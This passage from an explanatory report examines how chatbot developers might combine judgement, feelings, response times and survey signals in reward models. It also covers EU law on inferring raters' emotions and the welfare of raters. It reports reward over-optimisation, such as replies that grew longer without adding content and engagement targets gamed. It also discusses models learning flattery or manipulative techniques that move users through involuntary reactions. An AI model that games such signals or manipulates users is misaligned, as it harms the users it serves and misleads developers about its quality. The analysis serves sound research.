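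| Highest feeling, with judgement of at least 1.5 | Gentle | The minimum for judgement |
| Highest judgement, with feeling of at least 0 | Reassuring | The minimum for feeling |
| Separate reward models | None until the developer adds a rule | The rule |
| Judgement alone, with feeling used to flag cases | Blunt, unless a reviewer steps in | How to handle flagged cases |

**Weighted sums.** Meta used a weighted sum of signals when it trained its chatbot on heart reactions. Weighted sums are easy to build, but a weight that suits one question may not suit another. Facebook once gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a thumbs up. According to Milli, Pierson and Garg, internal evidence linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxicity.

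*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) compared many weighted sums of predicted user behaviours for Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the researchers work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Their model predicted 39 behaviours, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or returning within a few days. For each weighting, the researchers used best-of-N sampling to pick the replies to a simulated user, and another model then estimated whether that user would come back.

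Rewarding agreement alone raised predicted returns by 95% as much as rewarding the researchers' chosen sum of 26 signals. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that they showed fewer signs of distress because they were disclosing less. Someone reassured about a mole might similarly stop mentioning it. Rewarding only signs of therapeutic progress produced more insight but also more negative feeling, and barely changed predicted returns.

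The 26-signal sum was the only one that increased positive feeling and appreciation without significantly changing negative feeling or distress. Another weighting predicted even more return visits, but the researchers didn't adopt it because it penalised long messages from users and discouraged disclosure. In a live trial, a model trained on the 26-signal sum brought more users back. The trial didn't measure whether their depression improved, because symptom surveys are hard to run at that scale.

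Combining signals didn't prevent over-optimisation. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model directly on the same sum, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words but added little content. Simulated users agreed less and disengaged more, although the sum rewarded agreement and penalised disengagement.

**Constraints.** *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness from preference labels and another to score harm from separate labels. It then trains the AI to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. In the mole example, a developer could maximise the score for feeling while requiring a minimum score for judgement.

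The usual method turns the constraint into a weight that adjusts itself. As *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out, training adds the constrained score to the target after multiplying it by a number $\lambda$, which rises while the model violates the constraint. For the mole, the total is

$$\text{feeling} + \lambda \times \text{judgement}$$

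The reassuring reply scores highest until $\lambda$ reaches about 1.1, the gentle one scores highest from there up to 5, and the blunt one scores highest above 5. The developer no longer picks the weight but still has to pick the minimum. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), loosening the limit on harm made the model more helpful but less harmless.

A limit on the average also allows bad individual answers. Suppose judgement about moles must average at least 1.5, and the gentle reply scores 1.8 for judgement while the dangerous one scores 0. A model that maximises feeling can then give the gentle reply five times out of six and the dangerous one otherwise, since 5/6 × 1.8 = 1.5. Later methods require a high-confidence guarantee or constrain the whole distribution of harm. For medical advice, a minimum for every reply would be safer, provided the judgement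 scores are accurate.

Training for one signal while setting a minimum for another can improve both. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reports a small experiment in which training for safety with a minimum level of helpfulness raised the average safety score from −1.90 to −1.60 and the helpfulness score from −0.89 to −0.65. But both scores came from models trained on preference labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well a constraint would work with data on feelings.

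Training a separate reward model for each signal lets a developer see when a reassuring reply scores well on feeling but badly on judgement, which a single total would hide. The developer can also try new weights without retraining the models, or combine the scores differently for medical questions and jokes.

A gap between two scores can also be a sign of over-optimisation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot for social conversation. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the old ones on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% of internal prompts. In a live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap as a warning and tries to keep a new version's win rate on the reward model below 65%. Both percentages measure preference, on different sets of prompts, but a developer could watch for gaps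 between judgement and feeling in the same way.

A signal that is too unreliable to train on can still be used to flag replies for review. OpenAI says that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but the user with the mole might give one to the blunt reply only because it frightened them. A doctor who reviewed the case could keep the advice and soften the wording.

*WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on users' reactions in real conversations. Users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a request, so another AI model checked whether negative reactions were justified. This check corrected only about 572 labels, but the reward model's results on safety tests improved significantly.

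Complaints alone would miss the reassuring reply, because the user would probably be grateful for it. A developer would also need to flag replies that people enjoy but careful raters judge to be poor. If the developer uses the same signal to choose which version to release, it becomes a target again, as thumbs ratings did for GPT-4o.

### Choice plus response time

The time someone takes to choose can help show how strongly they prefer one option. Unlike judgement and feeling, choice and response time may both depend on the same quantity, so combining them doesn't require deciding which matters more.

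In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, $+a$ for one option or $-a$ for the other. The evidence drifts at an average rate $v$, the strength of the preference. If the choice $c$ is coded as +1 or −1 and $t$ is the decision time, the averages are

$$\mathbb{E}[c] = \tanh(av), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

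and dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = \frac{v}{a}$$

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio of the two averages from earlier work to learn preferences across many options. The table, which assumes a threshold of 1 and arbitrary units of time, shows why response time helps.

| Preference strength | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Mean decision time |
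|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

As preference strength rises from 2 to 3, people's choices hardly change, but their decisions become almost a third faster. In simulations based on three datasets of human decisions, adding decision times to the choice data reduced mistakes in identifying the option a person liked best. It helped most when preferences were strong and made little difference when they were weak.

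The simple ratio can fail when people disagree. Suppose three-quarters of raters prefer response A with a strength of 0.5, and the rest prefer response B with a strength of 3. B is ahead by 0.375 on average, but A wins 55% of the votes. The ratio of the group's mean choice to its mean time also puts A ahead, by about 0.13.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) weight each choice by its response time, so that quick choices count for more. They prove that, with enough data, this recovers the average preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that response times also let a reward model adapt to unfamiliar kinds of rater when choices alone don't.

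Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 98 people choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Its estimate had a similarity of about 0.998 to the true average preference, where 1 is a perfect match. Choices alone reached 0.993 to 0.994, so they were already nearly sufficient in this case. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If they don't, a hasty rater can appear to have strong preferences.

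Response times are harder to use with chatbot responses, because most of the recorded time may be reading time. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) extended the method to neural reward models and got better results on pairs of AI-generated images. But they simulated both the choices and the times, so the test doesn't show that real people's response times would help.

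*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses decision times to estimate how strong preferences are. It assumes only that each person decides faster when their preference is stronger, so some people can be faster overall than others. With simulated times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a standard reward model to reach the same accuracy. It did poorly with real times from 227 crowdworkers who had compared chatbot responses, perhaps because they also had to rate several qualities and explain their choices. Agreement among the four people who labelled each pair was a better guide to preference strength, and using it raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points.

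Other signals recorded during a choice may also help. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, mouse and gaze features had more influence than response length in a model that predicted preferences. But this doesn't show how much less accurate the model would be without those features.

Even accurate response times would show only how strongly someone prefers a reply. A frightened user who immediately picks the reassuring reply about the mole would appear to strongly prefer it, and training would give that choice extra weight.

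### Surveys and engagement in content ranking

Online platforms have more experience than chatbot developers of combining what people say with what they do. The Twitter audit simulated a feed based on stated preferences, but several companies already use surveys in their rankings. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, five of which were using surveys about individual posts or videos. They asked a small random sample of users a question such as whether a post was worth their time, and trained a model to predict everyone else's answers. The ranking score could then combine these predicted answers with predicted clicks and likes.

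In a 15-day test on political posts in 2020, Facebook found that adding predicted answers to the "worth your time" question reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Predicted answers can be poor substitutes for real ones. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between the two, at which predictions would put only about 56% of random pairs in the right order. The wording of the question also matters. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the company chose the question to support a decision it had already made about what to reduce.

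The length of a test can also change its result. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, and after three weeks people were watching 0.5% less. After three months, viewing had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. When Facebook removed several quality measures from some users' rankings, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A developer that gave accuracy more weight and checked return visits two weeks later might abandon a change that would eventually have brought more people back.

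Some platforms also change the weights by topic. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop treated political and health content differently from other content. A chatbot developer could likewise give feeling some weight for requests for bedtime stories and none for medical questions about moles.

A chatbot in training can learn to write whatever the predicted survey overrates, as happened when Ash's replies doubled in length. This is an extra risk compared with feeds, which can only choose among posts that people have already written.

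## Whether raters' feelings should be measured

A developer that gives feelings any weight in training needs data about people's feelings, which would usually come from paid raters. It could ask raters how each response made them feel. It could also infer their feelings from data collected for another purpose, such as the note explaining a choice or the time they took to make it, or from their faces, voices or bodies.

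These practices give raters different amounts of control over what they reveal. Someone who wants to hide a bad morning can tick the neutral face on a questionnaire. Someone who writes an irritable note may not expect software to score it for irritation, but can write more carefully after finding out. Hardly anyone can control how much their fingers sweat.

### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, in the Act's preamble, justifies the ban by citing the poor reliability of such systems and the imbalance of power between workers and employers. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

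The ban doesn't specify what data the inference must be based on, but Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) apply the same limit to the ban. On this reading, companies may use software that infers emotion from the content of written text, but not from facial expressions, posture or typing rhythm. The Commission also counts voice, eye movements, heartbeat and EEG as biometric data, so the ban still covers most of the sensors that researchers have tried.

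The AI Act lists satisfaction as an emotion, and the Commission says that companies can't avoid the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace by calling an emotion an attitude. The Commission also interprets "workplace" broadly, so the ban covers virtual workplaces, contractors, trainees and volunteers. A freelancer who rates responses from home in Lisbon is therefore covered. A program that inferred from this rater's face that a response had pleased them would almost certainly be illegal. A questionnaire is probably legal under the Act, because the rater reports the feeling and no AI system infers it.

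Other cases are harder to classify. The Commission would let a university use software that tracks where students look during an online exam, but not software that also detects their anxiety. A developer could presumably record which words a rater looked at longest, but not infer that those words had upset them. Recording decision times may also be allowed, because a simple timestamp may not be biometric data and the strength of a preference may not be an emotion. Fatigue counts as a physical state, so developers may use a camera to detect whether raters are tired, but not whether they are sad. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that it is unclear whether the ban covers moods, which are a large part of a rater's state.

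Article 5(1)(f) has no general exception for data that managers don't use, such as emotion scores that would only train a chatbot and never affect the rater. The Commission does allow call centres to use emotion recognition to coach their staff, if the human resources department never sees the results and they have no effect on the working relationship, but in that case the workers themselves are being trained.

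The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the ban means. If the court read the ban literally and didn't limit it to biometric data, inferring emotions from raters' written notes would also be illegal.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and left the existing ban on inferring workers' emotions unchanged. It also lets companies process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to correct biases that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. A developer worried that strained raters produce biased labels might try to rely on this provision, but it creates no exception to the ban on inferring workers' emotions in Article 5.

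### Raters abroad and research volunteers

Many raters live outside the European Union. According to the European Commission, the Act applies to organisations that use an AI system if they are based in the EU or if someone uses the system's output there. The ban therefore seems to apply to a French developer even if its raters are in Kenya.

It is less clear whether the ban applies to an American developer with raters in Kenya. Europeans may use the finished chatbot, but the emotion classifier's output is a set of scores that might never leave the developer's computers. The ban probably wouldn't apply, although no court has decided the point. It would be more likely to apply if the raters were in Portugal, particularly if a Portuguese vendor ran the classifier.

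The Act excludes AI systems that organisations develop and use solely for scientific research. A university that recorded volunteers' faces to find out whether expressions predict regret would probably qualify. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion doesn't cover an emotion classifier that a company uses every day to produce training labels for an unreleased chatbot, because the classifier is a separate AI system that the company has already put into service. The company couldn't avoid the ban by calling its raters volunteers, because the ban covers volunteers who work for an organisation. Even excluded research has to comply with data protection law.

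### Data protection and platform work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to every way of measuring feelings, including questionnaires, if the developer can link the data to a person. It gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify someone. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the GDPR's definition of biometric data is narrower than the AI Act's because the data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A record of skin conductance might therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. If the developer used the record to infer that a rater was depressed, it would probably be health data.

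Regulators objected to emotion recognition at work before the AI Act existed. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls, and ordered it to stop. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, so the bank's conduct was unlawful even without the extra protection for biometric data. It also said the bank should have considered employees' interests separately because of their subordinate position.

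The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) sets a stricter rule for platforms that use automated systems to organise paid work. It bars them from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers self-employed people and mentions small online tasks such as tagging, so it probably covers many rating platforms. It applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based.

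This rule isn't limited to biometric data, so it could cover questionnaires. Suppose a platform asked raters about their mood and its software then gave distressing tasks only to those who felt well. The software would be using data about emotions to allocate work, which the directive forbids even if the aim is to protect people. It is less certain whether the rule would apply if the answers went only into a training dataset.

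| Practice | AI Act, on the Commission's reading | Platform work directive |
|---|---|---|
| Asking raters how they feel | Probably allowed | Banned if an automated system uses the answers to monitor workers or make decisions about them |
| Inferring feelings from written notes | Allowed | Banned in the same systems |
| Inferring feelings from typing rhythm, face, voice or body | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned in the same systems |

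In the United States, the rules vary by state. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get a written release before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless. But the law allows employers to make signing the release a condition of employment. A developer in Illinois could therefore refuse work to raters who don't accept the camera, whereas in the EU a rater's agreement wouldn't make the camera legal. In a 2024 case against Meta, a federal appeals court held that the Illinois law doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone, so some emotion recognition software may fall outside it.

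### Who might benefit

Under these restrictions, preference data will leave out any reactions that raters can't put into words. But nobody has shown that sensors predict a response's usefulness better than raters' own scores do. For now, the possible loss of information justifies running experiments, but not monitoring a workforce.

Raters' working conditions provide a more pressing argument. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* on Kenyan workers who had labelled text for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama. They read descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a tool to detect such material. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Some said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, although Sama put the figure at 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred and that counselling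 sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama disputed their account of the counselling.

Those workers were classifying harmful text, not comparing a chatbot's responses. In 2025 *The Guardian* interviewed people who rated responses from Google's AI models through the contractor GlobalLogic. They said their time limits had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15 or less. One said nobody had warned her that the work would include violent and sexual material. Interviews like these show that distress isn't confined to content moderation, though they can't show how common it is.

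Defenders of measurement can argue that raters in distress may hide it for fear of losing work, or may not notice it until they are ill. Software that detected a change over several weeks could prompt a break or an offer of counselling. But the European Commission says the medical and safety exceptions don't cover systems that detect burnout or depression at work, or that monitor stress generally.

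Raters may have good reason to hide their distress. If a vendor gives fewer shifts to people who seem fragile, a sensor will only make it harder for raters to protect their income. The vendor has less intrusive options. It already knows which prompts each rater has seen, so it can limit the number of disturbing ones. It can also let raters skip those prompts without losing pay, and fund counselling that is kept confidential from managers.

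The best reply is that a fixed limit treats all raters alike, although the same 20 passages may hardly affect one and keep another awake for a week. A device whose readings only the rater could see would allow for this without informing the vendor. But in the EU, an employer that gave raters one that inferred anxiety could still be breaking the ban, so asking them in confidence how they feel would be safer.

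The case for inferring feelings is strongest for people who can't speak or type, though it doesn't justify putting sensors on raters who can click a button. EEG could give some people with these disabilities a practical way to reject a chatbot's response, and without such tools preference data will continue to exclude them. They would use the system for their own purposes and could decide when to turn it on. The medical exception might cover some of these uses at work, since the Commission accepts emotion recognition that assists employees with autism or improves accessibility for people who are blind or deaf.

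### Whether raters can refuse

Consent means little if people would lose their income by refusing. A rater who earns $2 an hour may accept a camera because they would otherwise have no work. Making the camera optional and paying extra for it doesn't solve the problem, because a bonus of $1 an hour would be a 50% pay rise. The European Union's directive on platform work therefore states that platforms shouldn't rely on workers' consent to process their personal data.

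The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, takes a slightly less strict view of employees in general. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, it accepts that employees can sometimes consent freely if refusing has no adverse consequences. It gives the example of a film crew that wants to record in part of an office, where employees who don't want to appear can work at equivalent desks elsewhere in the building. A similar arrangement for raters would give those who refuse a sensor the same tasks at the same pay. If the law permits the study at all, an independent laboratory could also recruit the participants, so that the developer and the vendor never learn who refused.

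A study like this would need only a few hundred participants, not a whole workforce. However, people who agree to a sensor may react differently from those who refuse, for example because they are less self-conscious. The researchers could check for this by comparing the two groups' ordinary ratings, if both groups agreed to share them.

Reporting only averages gives participants further protection, but less than it might seem. Suppose that ten raters give a response an average valence of 5.0, and that the average falls to 4.8 when an eleventh rater joins. Anyone who sees both averages can work out the new rater's score:

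$$11 \times 4.8 - 10 \times 5.0 = 2.8$$

The laboratory could prevent this by publishing one average for each response after collecting all the data, and then deleting the individual scores. Averaging also doesn't avoid the AI Act's ban if the software infers each person's emotion first.

### Feelings that people reject

A rater can also object that a feeling doesn't represent what they want. Someone may laugh at a joke and then mark it down because they think it is cruel. Someone else may feel uneasy about a story whose hero has a foreign name, recognise the unease as prejudice and give the story a high score. If the developer adds these measured feelings to the training data, the laugh counts in favour of the joke and the unease counts against the story, which is the opposite of what each rater decided.

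In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their desires. He gave the example of an addict who craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving, and who identifies with the wish to resist. Raters who overrule their first reaction are in much the same position, and a developer that gives that reaction extra weight sides with the part of them that they reject.

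A developer could reply that a feeling is information about a response and needn't count as a vote. The cruel joke made people laugh, whether or not they approve of laughing. The developer could also show raters their recorded reactions and let them delete any they don't endorse. But raters would be giving a second judgement about their feelings, and might invent reasons for it, as people in the jam and poster studies seem to have done. They might also delete reactions that were merely embarrassing, including accurate signs that a response had hurt them.

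Storing feelings separately from preferences avoids some of this. If many raters laughed at a joke and then gave it a low rating, the developer would learn that users may enjoy something they disapprove of, and could decide openly what to do about it.

### Models that learn to move people

Training on feelings could also harm people who never agreed to it. A reward model that predicts emotional reactions gives a chatbot an incentive to produce them, whether or not they serve the user's interests. Verbal ratings also have this problem, because people rate flattery highly. But a rater who recognises flattery can lower the score, even if they can't help feeling pleased. Training on involuntary reactions could therefore reward techniques that work even on people who would object to them.

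An advertiser or political campaign that obtained the reward model could also use it to test thousands of messages and send the one predicted to cause the most fear. Raters who had agreed to help improve a chatbot wouldn't have agreed to this use.

The law offers only partial protection. The AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques only if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might not cover a chatbot that made millions of people slightly more reluctant to end a conversation. The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't protect users, so companies may infer their customers' emotions, subject to other laws and to duties for high-risk systems. Those duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

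Moving people isn't always manipulative, however. A doctor who has learned which words frighten patients can use that knowledge to keep them listening. The user with the changing mole would probably not mind learning that the developer had softened the warning so that they would read to the end and make an appointment, but would probably mind if the aim had been to make them renew their subscription. As a rough test, a developer could ask whether users would still accept a technique after hearing what it was for.

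Developers could also use feelings to evaluate models but not to train them. This reduces the pressure towards manipulation without removing it, because choosing which version to release is also a form of selection. Suppose that a developer has 20 versions of a chatbot, and that their scores for pleasant feeling are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5 with how manipulative they are. The best of 20 versions scores about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. If the developer releases that version, it should expect it to be more manipulative than average by

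$$0.5 \times 1.87 \approx 0.93$$

standard deviations. If it instead discards only the version with the worst score and chooses among the other 19 on other grounds, the expected increase is

$$0.5 \times \frac{1.87}{19} \approx 0.05$$

standard deviations. The correlation is invented, but the second figure will always be a nineteenth of the first.

Feelings are therefore safer as a warning than as a goal, provided that someone reads the responses before the developer discards a version.
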